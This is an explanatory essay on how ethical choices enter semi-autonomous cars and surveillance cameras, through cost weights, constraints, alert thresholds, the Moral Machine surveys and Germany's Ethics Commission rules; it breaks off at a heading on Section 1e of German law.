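# Ethical choices made in real time by semi-autonomous vehicles and surveillance cameras

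## How an ethical choice gets into a machine that acts within seconds

A semi-autonomous system perceives and acts, or raises an alert, by itself, while people keep some part in supervising it, checking its output or taking over from it. Two kinds that work within seconds have reached public streets: cars that steer and brake on their own, and cameras whose software picks out a face or a weapon and notifies someone. A human driver who swerves around a child acts mostly on instinct, but as the Bavarian research institute bidt points out, companies must program the principles behind an automated car's decisions in advance. Similarly programmed cars then repeat those decisions wherever they drive, so the decisions affect more people than one driver's habits do.

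Most of the ethical choices in a machine's split-second action lie in numbers and rules that were in place before it acted, and finding them requires going through its processing step by step.

### The driving loop

Developers have traditionally built driving systems as a chain of modules, and the survey *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual order. A perception module turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. A prediction module forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. The planner chooses the car's path and speed several times a second, and a control layer converts that choice into steering, throttle and braking before the cycle repeats.

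Sensing involves ethical choices as well as engineering. Whoever decides how many sensors to pay for, and on which roads and in what weather the car may drive, also determines how early a pedestrian on a dark road appears in the car's data.

Classifying means attaching a label and a degree of confidence to each object. Someone has to choose the labels. If a car's software has no category for "motorcyclist without a helmet", the car cannot treat that rider differently from one who wears a helmet, and its designers may have intended this.

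Predictions are also probabilistic. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) describes a hypothetical car that calculates a 90% probability that there is a pedestrian on the sidewalk ahead, a 70% probability that she will run into the road, and a 98% probability that its blind spot is clear. These probabilities can't determine whether the car should change lanes until someone has specified how bad each possible crash would be.

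Most of the explicit value judgements enter the machine in the planning step. The last step, acting, adds another about how hard the car may brake, because a hard stop can hurt passengers or surprise the driver behind.

Many newer systems blur these steps. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), another survey, describes designs in which developers train perception, prediction and planning together, with the final driving behaviour as the goal. Developers of such a system still make value judgements, but they make them by choosing the training examples and what the training rewards. An outsider will find these judgements harder to identify than a weight in a formula.

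### Costs, constraints and risk

A planner has to rank possible movements, and the usual tool is a cost function: a formula that scores each possible action, the lowest score being the one the planner picks. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, begin with a car that only has to follow a line smoothly:

J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the predicted gap between the car and its desired path at the i-th moment ahead, δ is the steering angle, and C₁ and C₂ are weights. A large C₂ gives gentle steering but lets the car drift a little from its desired path, while a small C₂ keeps it close to that path, even if this requires jerky steering.

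This involves little ethics until engineers add a term for damage to other road users. The weights then begin to determine how much each person's safety counts. Gerdes and Thornton, two Stanford engineers, compare the method to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome, and they describe awkward results. A car that minimises total damage may injure its own passenger to spare others. A car that puts a heavy weight on its occupants might give pedestrians little protection, since hitting a pedestrian generally hurts the occupants less than hitting another vehicle does.

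The alternative is a hard constraint, a limit that the system may not cross whatever the value of the cost function. Gerdes and Thornton prefer hard constraints to seeking the same effect through extreme weights, such as weighting a collision a million times as heavily as a turn of the wheel. They warn that such lopsided weights can make the mathematics unstable and produce extreme actions. They compare hard constraints to deontological ethics, in which some duties hold regardless of the outcome.

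Constraints can conflict. If no available movement satisfies all of them, the planner's problem has no solution, which is the mathematical form of a dilemma. The common remedy is a soft constraint, a rule that the software replaces with a very large penalty when the problem becomes unsolvable. A car that drives by rules therefore falls back on weights in the emergencies people worry about most. Gerdes and Thornton propose setting those weights so that the car avoids pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. Goodall objects that such a ranking ignores probability and severity. A car following it might speed up for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle when it could have braked and had a much milder crash. The objection seems right for any version that treats every collision as equally bad whatever the speed. A designer could answer it by adding severity to the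 weights, but the ranking would lose the simplicity that made it attractive.

The choice between rule and cost also matters when nobody is in danger. Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car on a two-lane road with an obstacle blocking its lane. When the lane markings were hard constraints, the car stopped and stayed there, adding to the obstruction for traffic behind it. When they were soft constraints with a low cost for crossing, the car passed on the left if no traffic was coming, and could use the shoulder if the opposite lane was too hazardous. Gerdes and Thornton conclude that collision avoidance is better treated as a rule and traffic law as a cost, because human drivers already weigh the law against other things, though they admit that a robot programmed to bend traffic laws is "somewhat unsettling".

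Risk, the third idea, is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Goodall's illustration is a reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people, which gives an expected loss of one life. He also takes an example from a Google patent, in which a car waits behind a large truck that hides the traffic light. Moving left would improve the view and add some danger. The patent lists what could go wrong and gives each event a penalty:

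| Event | Severity | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car approaching in the left lane hits it from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits it | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| It hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| It loses what the camera shows from its present position | 10 | 10% | 1 |

On these figures, a one-in-100,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian carries the same weight as a one-in-ten chance of losing a camera view. Goodall cautions that the severities are only examples and may not match anything in use, but any planner of this type needs severity values, and someone has to choose them. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) similarly describes calculating the probability of a collision as mainly a technical task, while estimating the harm raises ethical questions.

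Minimising total risk can also be unfair. Goodall describes a car in the middle lane of a freeway, between a truck on its left and a small car on its right. To minimise overall harm, the middle car edges away from the truck, because a crash with the small car would be less severe. Over millions of miles, this gives truck drivers slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, though nobody consulted either group. A passenger would be unlikely to see the car's position in its lane as a moral decision.

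### How much the person still does

Cars differ in how much of the driving they do themselves. The standard scale, set out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by the engineering association SAE International, sorts driving features into six levels. At Level 0, the driver does everything. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature handles both, but the driver must watch the road and step in when necessary. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under set conditions, and a person must take over when it signals. A Level 4 system also handles its own failures within those conditions, so nobody aboard has to be ready to take over. A Level 5 system has no such limits on where it can drive. The online glossary *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the rule of thumb that anyone who is supposed to pay attention is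 still driving.

Manufacturers assign these levels themselves, according to what they designed the feature to do, and no test can establish them. Under SAE's definitions, someone who falls asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car is still the person who should take over. A company that chooses a level also chooses what it will expect of the human, whether or not people are good at it.

SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", partly because even the most advanced systems follow algorithms and users' commands rather than governing themselves. The looser term "semi-autonomous" is more useful here because it covers a Level 2 car with an attentive driver, a test car with a safety driver whose job is to take over when the system fails, and a driverless taxi with remote staff who respond to the car's requests for guidance but don't steer it. It also covers automatic emergency braking, which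 SAE leaves outside its levels of driving automation because it intervenes only for a moment.

A camera system is semi-autonomous when its software selects what deserves attention and a person, at least officially, decides how to respond.

### The camera loop and the alert threshold

Such a system first detects candidates in the video, such as a face or a shape that could be a gun. It scores each candidate by how closely it resembles the target. In face matching, it compares each face with a watchlist, the set of images of people the operator hopes to find. If the score exceeds the alert threshold, the software raises an alert. A person then checks the alert, a step called human review, and guards or police may respond.

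People make value judgements all along this chain. They choose the places to watch, the objects or people to look for, and the training images, which affect whose faces the software gets wrong. The rules for review set how long the reviewer has and whether a "no" stops the response, which may be a polite question or a drawn weapon. A car's system acts through the brakes and steering, but a camera's system alerts people, who may treat the alert as better evidence than it is.

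The threshold is the most compact of these judgements, and cars have one as well, for how sure the software must be of an obstacle before it brakes. Two errors are possible. A miss is a failure to react to something that is there, and a false alert is a reaction when nothing dangerous or wanted is there. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, and let C_miss and C_false be the costs of the two errors, with correct decisions costing nothing. Staying quiet then has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and reacting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. The system should react when

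p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (C_miss + C_false) > C_false, and therefore

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alert, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%. Elkan (2001) derived the general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. He stressed that it can be right to act as if something were true when it probably isn't, which people often find strange. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, use the example of airport security, which is closer to surveillance. Missing a passenger with a bomb is far worse than searching an innocent one.

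The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alert, so one can also use the formula to calculate that ratio from the threshold. An operator who sets the threshold at 5% is treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alert, even if nobody in the organisation has discussed the number.

That inference holds only if the score is a true probability, and often it isn't. Elkan notes that some common classifiers rank cases in roughly the right order but give estimates far too close to 0 or 1. The correct probability also depends on the base rate, the share of examined cases that contain the target. Suppose developers train a detector on images half of which show a gun, and it gives a new image a 90% probability of showing one. If only one in a thousand images from the installed camera shows a gun, Elkan's correction lowers that 90% to about 0.9%, just under the 1% threshold.

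The theory has another gap, which no correction closes. As Ling and Sheng remark, it usually takes the costs as given, so it does not determine how many searches of innocent people equal one missed bomb. It also adds up costs that fall on different people, since the person a guard wrongly stops is seldom the person the alert would have protected.

### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

Machine ethics studies how machines could take moral considerations into account. The philosopher Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006) and explained them for a wider audience in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Examples are a cash machine that pays out the right amount and a cockpit alarm that warns pilots when the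 ground is near. An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to the situation and finds reasonable resolutions when they conflict. The other two kinds are machines whose actions merely have ethical effects and full ethical agents, which have consciousness and free will, as normal adult humans do.

An alert threshold makes a camera system an implicit agent at most. Planners are harder to classify. A planner that computes the harm to each road user handles ethically relevant information, but it cannot evaluate the weights it uses, so it is probably closer to an implicit agent than an explicit one. In 2009, Moor thought sophisticated explicit agents were still some way off.

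Public debate has mostly started from the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later elaborated. A tram is heading for five people, and a bystander can switch it to another track, where it will kill one. In the automotive version, the car's software replaces the bystander and may have to choose between a child in the road and the passenger. Goodall finds such cases useful for bringing out people's intuitions and for testing a proposed rule. Under a rule to maximise safety, for instance, a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists would always hit the one wearing a helmet, which many people would find unfair. But the thought experiment leaves out the many options and uncertain outcomes of real driving. Goodall worries that critics who dismiss the trolley problem as unrealistic will also dismiss the ethics of automated driving, even though questions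 about following distance and room for pedestrians come up on almost every trip.

### Who could make the choice

Designers already make many of these ethical choices when they set weights and thresholds. Regulators and legislators can forbid some settings or require others. An owner or operator may also choose, as when a police force sets the threshold on its own cameras, or a driver presses the emergency button to take back control from the car. The system itself could also choose, if it could reason about the case in front of it.

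These candidates can conflict within a second. Gerdes and Thornton ask whether a car that predicts an imminent crash should hand control to a human who presses the button, given that the human may have been doing something else until then. The car's sensors cover all directions, but the human may better understand what is going on. Aircraft makers have faced the same question about cockpit automation and have not all answered it the same way.

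## The Moral Machine experiment: asking the public whom a car should spare

In 2016, a research group led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) started asking the public how driverless cars should choose between lives. Visitors to its website, the Moral Machine, saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and had to pick which of two groups would die. The site spread quickly online. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. More than 2.3 million people took part.

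### The scenarios

In every scenario, one group of one to five characters died if the car stayed on course, and another group died if it swerved. The software drew the characters from a cast of 20 that included a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, doctors, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car.

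Visitors judged 13 scenarios in a session. Twelve tested six factors, with two scenarios for each factor: whether the car should spare humans or pets, more lives or fewer, the young or the old, the fit or the unfit, people of high or low social status, and women or men. In each of these scenarios, the software also randomly varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The thirteenth was entirely random. The other twelve were drawn from about 26 million possible scenarios, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

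The design is complicated because the researchers wanted to compare the factors. A survey only about whether a car should spare the young can't show whether people care more about age than about the number of lives.

### Estimating a preference from clicks

For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more often visitors spared a group with a given feature than a group with the opposite feature, averaged over everything else in the scenarios:

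ΔP = P(spared | feature) − P(spared | opposite feature)

Statisticians call this an average marginal component effect. The averaging works because the software assigned the other features at random. Young groups were no more likely than old ones to be crossing legally, for instance, so a preference for sparing law-abiding pedestrians could not be mistaken for a preference for sparing young ones. Where the design linked two features, Awad and colleagues restricted the comparison. Passengers cannot cross against a light, so they were compared with pedestrians only in scenarios without crossing signals.

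For age, ΔP was 0.49. Visitors had to spare either the younger group or the older one, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and visitors spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%. For staying on course rather than swerving, ΔP was only 0.06, so visitors chose to stay on course about 53% of the time and to swerve about 47%.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for sparing people crossing legally was moderate, and those for sparing people of higher status, the fit and women were weaker. The weakest were for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course. In the manuscript version of their paper, Awad and colleagues call these two preferences too weak to be fully relevant to policy debates.

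Copying these figures into a car's cost function would be a mistake. The 0.49 describes how people clicked when the groups differed in age. The ranking also depends partly on which groups the designers chose to compare. The researchers later added some scenarios with similar groups on both sides, such as men against men, but left them out of the main results. Awad and colleagues estimate that giving those scenarios equal representation would halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species, and increase the effects of legality, swerving and being a passenger.

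The sample was also unrepresentative. Around 70% of participants were men, and most were university-educated and in their 20s or 30s. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match census figures for age, gender, income and education, little changed except the preference for sparing pedestrians. This is somewhat reassuring, but reweighting assumes, for example, that older women who visited the website think like older women who didn't.

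### Three clusters of countries

The researchers then calculated the nine preferences for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped the countries with the most similar results, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with a history of French influence.

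The preferences for sparing young people and people of high status were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. Awad and colleagues also found that respondents from countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, and that respondents from countries with greater economic inequality treated rich and poor characters less equally.

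That last correlation should worry anyone who wants to program cars to follow local opinion, because those cars would reproduce the inequality around them. A car that followed national preferences would also have to change its weights when it crossed from Germany, which is in the Western cluster, into France, which is in the Southern. But the main preferences had the same direction in all three clusters, and the researchers take this as a sign that some common ground is possible.

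### Approving of a car and buying it

Asking people what a car should do is different from asking which car they want. Three of the Moral Machine's creators, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, had already asked Americans both questions in six online surveys in 2015. They paid each participant 25 cents and excluded those who failed a simple attention check, which left 1,928 people in all (*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, 2016).

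In the first survey (182 participants), 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second (451 participants), only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved. In the third (259 participants), people imagined a family member in the car with them and still rated the sacrifice as moral, somewhat above the midpoint of the scale.

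But they didn't want to own a car that minimised casualties. On a scale of 1 to 100, their median likelihood of buying one was 19, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In the fourth survey (267 participants), people divided 100 points among different algorithms. The one that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but 33 as a program for their own.

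A government could remove the temptation by requiring every car to minimise casualties, and the last two surveys asked about such a rule. The 376 participants in the fifth were more willing to accept a legal duty of self-sacrifice for algorithms than for human drivers, though average agreement stayed below the midpoint even when ten lives were at stake. Among the 393 in the sixth, the median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for a regulated one. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that if automated cars prevent many ordinary crashes, a rule that puts buyers off could cause more deaths than it prevents.

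The survey evidence for this is thin because it consists of stated intentions about a product that almost none of the participants had used. The researchers warn that the gap between 59 and 21 might not last. A person riding in a driverless taxi doesn't buy the car, and may never think about how the operator has configured it. Still, the conflict between what people approve of and what they would choose for themselves appeared in several differently worded surveys, and it is directly relevant to whether owners should be allowed to choose.

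### Should the owner choose?

The philosopher Jason Millar posed what he called the tunnel problem in 2014. You are riding in an automated car on a single-lane mountain road, approaching a narrow tunnel, when a child runs out, trips and falls in front of the entrance. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you. Millar asks how the car should react and who should decide.

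He leans towards letting the passenger decide. He treats the case as an end-of-life decision, and argues that engineers who settle it in advance impose their values on somebody else's death, much as a paternalistic doctor might. In a readers' poll by the Open Roboethics Initiative, 64% said the car should go straight on and kill the child. Asked who should decide, 44% chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers and 12% the manufacturer or designer.

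The medical comparison has an important limit, because a patient who refuses treatment is deciding about her own life, whereas the passenger in the tunnel case is also deciding about the child's. Millar shows that engineers have no obvious right to make this choice, but the passenger has no obvious right to make it either.

The legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor explored what it would mean to let passengers choose. In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), they imagine a dial in the car that runs from altruistic, which favours other people, to egoistic, which favours the passengers, with an impartial setting in the middle. The manufacturer would have to supply the dial and make sure that the car followed its setting. Part of their reason for giving the choice to passengers, whose own lives are at risk, is legal. The law often excuses a person who harms someone else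 to save her own life in an emergency, but it is much less clear that it would excuse a company that had planned the same harm months earlier.

In a planner, such a knob could be a single weight. Let w be the weight on harm to the passengers and 1 − w the weight on harm to everybody else. If the car must either kill its one passenger or kill five pedestrians, swerving costs w × 1 and going straight costs (1 − w) × 5. The car swerves when

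w < 5(1 − w), or w < 5/6

At the impartial setting, w = 1/2, the passenger dies. To survive in this scenario, she has to turn the knob past 5/6, which means valuing her own life at more than five times a stranger's. The knob would at least make people state this ratio. Going by the surveys, many would choose a setting that strongly favours themselves.

In *Autonomous Cars* (2017), Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue for one mandatory setting that minimises overall harm. They think letting people choose their own settings would lead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by choosing selfishly, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did.

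A small example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Suppose two families each face two emergencies. In one, a member of the first family is alone in a car and three members of the second are on the crossing ahead. In the other, the roles are reversed. A protective car kills the three pedestrians, and a car that minimises deaths kills its own passenger. The table gives the number of deaths in each family:

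| | Second family's car is protective | Second family's car minimises deaths |
|---|---|---|
| **First family's car is protective** | First loses 3, second loses 3 | First loses 0, second loses 4 |
| **First family's car minimises deaths** | First loses 4, second loses 0 | First loses 1, second loses 1 |

If the second family has a protective car, the first family loses three members with a protective car and four with one that minimises deaths. If the second family's car minimises deaths, the first loses nobody with a protective car and one member without. The protective car is better for the first family either way, and the same reasoning applies to the second. Both therefore buy protective cars and lose three members each, when they could have lost one each if both cars minimised deaths. A mandatory setting that minimises deaths limits the loss to one member per family, so on this argument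 it is in both families' interest to accept it.

The argument follows from the table, but the table assumes that both families spend equal time in cars and on crossings. Someone who drives alone everywhere and rarely walks would bear more of the risk under the rule and get less of the protection. A government could still defend the rule as fair, but it could no longer claim that the rule serves everyone's interest. The mandatory setting would also deter some buyers. Dilemmas of this kind are presumably rare compared with ordinary crashes, so even a modest delay in adopting safer cars might lead to more deaths than the setting prevents. This is a reason for governments to be careful about how they introduce such a rule, and a weaker reason to let everyone choose egoism.

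### A setting that owners did have

No carmaker has sold an ethical knob of this kind, but Tesla has let its customers choose how assertively their cars drive. Its driver-assistance software, then called Full Self-Driving Beta, steered and braked on city streets while the driver was supposed to supervise. By late 2021, drivers could choose among profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive. When set to drive more assertively, a car could roll through an all-way stop without halting. According to Tesla's recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator, it did so at up to 5.6 miles per hour, and only if the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

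Tesla met with NHTSA in January 2022 and agreed to recall about 54,000 cars, which it did by disabling the function through a software update. It knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function.

Many human drivers do the same thing at an empty junction, and the function's conditions show that engineers had thought about when it would be safest. Gerdes and Thornton's proposal to treat traffic law as a cost would permit something similar, but the regulator treated the stop sign as a hard constraint. The regulator's position seems better here, because the conditions depended on the software seeing everyone at the junction. The owner gained a second or two, while a cyclist the cameras missed would have borne the risk without agreeing to any profile.

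Tesla kept its driving profiles. At the start of 2026, American drivers using the current version of the software could choose among five, ranging from Sloth, the most cautious, to Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the rest. When Mad Max appeared in October 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for information and said that the driver remained fully responsible for obeying traffic law. None of the five profiles lets an owner specify whose life the car should put first in an unavoidable crash. But they affect other people's safety, because a pedestrian is more likely to die if a faster car hits her. By picking a profile, owners already make a mild version of the choice that Contissa and his colleagues described, although the labels refer only to driving style.

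### Would people rather the car treated everyone equally?

The psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the Moral Machine's design had created some of the preferences it reported. A visitor who thought a car should ignore gender could not say so. She had to choose whether the car would kill the man or the woman, and the researchers counted her choice as a preference.

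To test this, they recruited roughly representative samples totaling 2,352 people in the United States and Britain and split them into two groups. One group had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. Their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The other group could also choose to treat the lives of both equally. In the forced choice between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available.

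The equal option was also the most popular answer for age, at about 80%, and for every other factor Bigman and Gray asked about except the number of lives. They point out that a car could easily treat people equally by ignoring such features or failing to detect them. They add that if the Moral Machine had asked people to choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

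Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who created the Moral Machine, argue in their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray that visitors who wanted a car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves when clicking. If millions had done so, the age preference would have vanished from the averages. They concede that nobody could state such a wish outright. They also object to the wording of Bigman and Gray's survey, in which the first two options contained the word "kill" and the equal option did not. The equal option could just as accurately have said that the car would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less attractive.

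Bigman and Gray had anticipated this objection. In a second study with 843 Americans, they worded the third option to state that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), although 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. The reply emphasizes the change in answers between the two wordings more than Bigman and Gray do. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

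The third point in the reply rests on new data. After their 13 decisions, some visitors to the Moral Machine had seen a page with a slider for each factor, which they could set to the middle to express indifference. Among the 585,531 people who used the page, the middle was the most common position for gender, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and swerving. It was also the most common for social status, although their decisions had shown a bias towards the rich. The slider answers still clearly favoured humans, larger groups, law-abiding pedestrians and the young.

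The sliders are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier clicks, and people tend to stay close to a starting point. But almost everyone moved at least one slider, and the pattern was similar when the researchers counted only the sliders people had moved.

The two sides disagree less than the exchange implies. Both find that people want a car to save more lives rather than fewer, and that there is little support, on reflection, for favouring women, athletes or executives. In a third study by Bigman and Gray, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, over one that also considered who they were. The remaining dispute is mostly about age. People seem to feel a strong pull towards saving a child and also to endorse a rule against weighing ages, and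 which of the two a survey detects depends on how the question is asked. An official German commission had already endorsed such a rule in 2017.

### What the car knows

In the Moral Machine, the car recognised everybody with complete certainty and knew exactly who would die. Awad and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic but explain that they needed it to keep the experiment manageable. Replacing certainties with probabilities can change the car's choice even if its values stay the same. Suppose that swerving into a wall has a 90% chance of killing the one passenger, while braking in a straight line gives each of five pedestrians a 10% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 for swerving and 0.5 for braking, so a car that minimises expected deaths would brake. If swerving were certain to kill the passenger and braking were certain to kill all five pedestrians, the same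 car would swerve.

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, thinks the mismatch is more fundamental. She expects automated cars to rely on a mathematical model called a partially observable Markov decision process. The car never knows the true state of the road, so it assigns probabilities to the possible states, picks the action with the best expected reward over time, observes what happens, updates its probabilities and picks again. It never faces a single choice between two known outcomes. By the time a crash is unavoidable, the car has already made many small choices about speed and distance, any of which might have prevented it.

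She adds that a car that learns from rewards would have to practise a dilemma hundreds or thousands of times, with someone telling it each time which outcome was right. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University let a small drone crash 11,500 times while it learned to fly. Nobody would train a car that way with real pedestrians, and simulations help only if the engineers already know which outcome is right.

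Roff is persuasive about the mechanics, but whoever chooses what the training rewards still has to decide how much worse it is to hit five people than one. She accepts this, since she wants the public to scrutinise the objectives engineers give their systems.

### From a preference to a justification

Even a perfect survey would not settle whether cars should do what most people want. Roff points out that surveys show what people think, which may differ from what morality requires. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, Goodall observed that Moral Machine respondents had endorsed some unethical actions, such as putting dogs ahead of criminals.

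The researchers mostly agree. They write that public preferences need not be the primary arbiter of policy, and in a note on method Awad and colleagues say they do not suggest that cars should discriminate by any of the categories in the experiment. They defend collecting the data on practical grounds, arguing that people who find a car's principles repugnant will refuse to buy it or tolerate it on their streets. A government that gives children no special status should therefore expect to have to explain itself after the first widely reported death. This argument seems right, but it only gives officials a reason to find out what the public thinks and prepare their explanations, not a reason to follow public preferences.

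The philosopher Patrick Lin, whom Roff discusses, defends a different use of trolley cases, which is to isolate particular assumptions, such as whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die. He adds that programmers bear more responsibility for a bad outcome because they have time to get the decision right.

Geoff Keeling's *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives a fuller defence and rejects four arguments for ignoring such cases. Critics say that the cases will never happen, that they differ morally from real driving, that cars trained by machine learning cannot deliberate about them, and that they address the wrong question. Keeling replies, in outline, that the cases simplify a situation until one moral consideration stands out, and were never meant to forecast what cars will meet on the road. He argues that what people learn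 from them about the principles for distributing harm can inform the design of cars that distribute risk.

His defence works better for trolley cases in philosophy than for trolley cases in a poll. A philosopher who says the car should spare the child has to give a reason, and can then test it on another case. If the reason is that the child has more years left, it would also favour a healthy adult over a sick one of the same age, which many people would reject. If the reason is that children are less able to look after themselves in traffic, it supports slowing down near schools, which a planner can arrange without estimating the age of anyone in a crash. The Moral Machine recorded which group each visitor spared but did not collect visitors' reasons.

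## Germany's law on automated driving: a legislature rules out some choices

At the Paris Motor Show in October 2016, Christoph von Hugo, the Mercedes-Benz manager in charge of driver assistance and active safety, told *Car and Driver* that if the company's future cars could definitely save at least one person, they should "save the one in the car". Morris (2016), in *Fortune*, took this to mean that Mercedes would sacrifice pedestrians if there was no other way to save the driver and passengers.

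Von Hugo based his argument on what a car can predict, and did not claim that passengers matter more. A car can predict fairly well how its own belts and airbags will protect the people inside, but much less reliably whether swerving into a wall would save the pedestrian. But a fleet that followed this reasoning in every crash would treat pedestrians much as if their lives mattered less.

Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* printed the correction soon issued by Daimler, Mercedes' parent company. Daimler said that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives, that it had not decided in favour of occupants, and that German law did not permit a decision for one person and against another. It also claimed that von Hugo had been misquoted. That claim is hard to believe in full, since Auto Express' *Mercedes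 autonomous cars will protect occupants before pedestrians* printed the same quotes and presented the policy as something Mercedes had told Auto Express reporters. In the *Car and Driver* interview, von Hugo did add that 99% of the engineering work went into preventing such situations.

Germany had no statute on crash choices at the time, so Daimler was presumably relying on general criminal and constitutional law.

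### The Ethics Commission's rules

A government commission had just begun to work on the question. The transport minister had appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which first met on 30 September 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. Its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, the president of the country's main motoring club, and senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. In June 2017 the commission published 20 rules, a handful of which concern crashes.

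The Commission wanted developers to prevent dilemmas, for example by limiting where the cars drive and making them drive defensively. If harm is still unavoidable, the car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. The members had doubts about this ranking. Hitting a road tanker counts as damage to property, but the oil spill could hurt people later, and so could a crash that cuts off a city's electricity. They adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it would give the right answer in most cases.

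The Commission also banned any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. This conflicts with the views of visitors to the Moral Machine, who strongly preferred to spare the young.

The Commission prohibited "offsetting" victims, meaning that a car may not sacrifice one person to save several others. Under the same rule, however, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". A 2006 Constitutional Court ruling on a law about hijacked aircraft helps explain how both can be true. The court held that the state may not shoot down a plane full of innocent people to save others on the ground, because this would treat the passengers as mere instruments. In an interview, TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a member of the Commission explained that a car's software is different because the people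 in the plane are identifiable, whereas a programmer who writes a general rule to reduce casualties doesn't know who the victims will be.

The Commission compares such a rule to compulsory vaccination, which lowers the risk for everyone but will harm a few people, and nobody knows beforehand who they will be. The comparison holds only if the programming reduces the risk to every road user equally.

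The argument is clever, but it depends on viewing the decision from the programmer's position. By the time the car carries out the rule, the victim is in front of it, and she could reasonably complain that it is about to kill her to save others. The members seem to have recognized this problem. They could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and it can save only some of them, and they recommended further study.

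The Commission also wrote in its rules that people involved in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved. This bears on von Hugo's remark because it seems to rule out saving a passenger by sacrificing a pedestrian. But the Commission also refused to require car users to give up their lives for others. If a car can only hit a wall or a pedestrian, it's not clear how to respect both statements.

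One reason is that the Commission did not think such cases could be programmed in an ethically unquestionable way. A human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law, but a court may later consider the circumstances and decide that he was not culpable. The Commission saw no good way to turn such after-the-fact judgments into instructions written in advance.

### Section 1e, clause by clause

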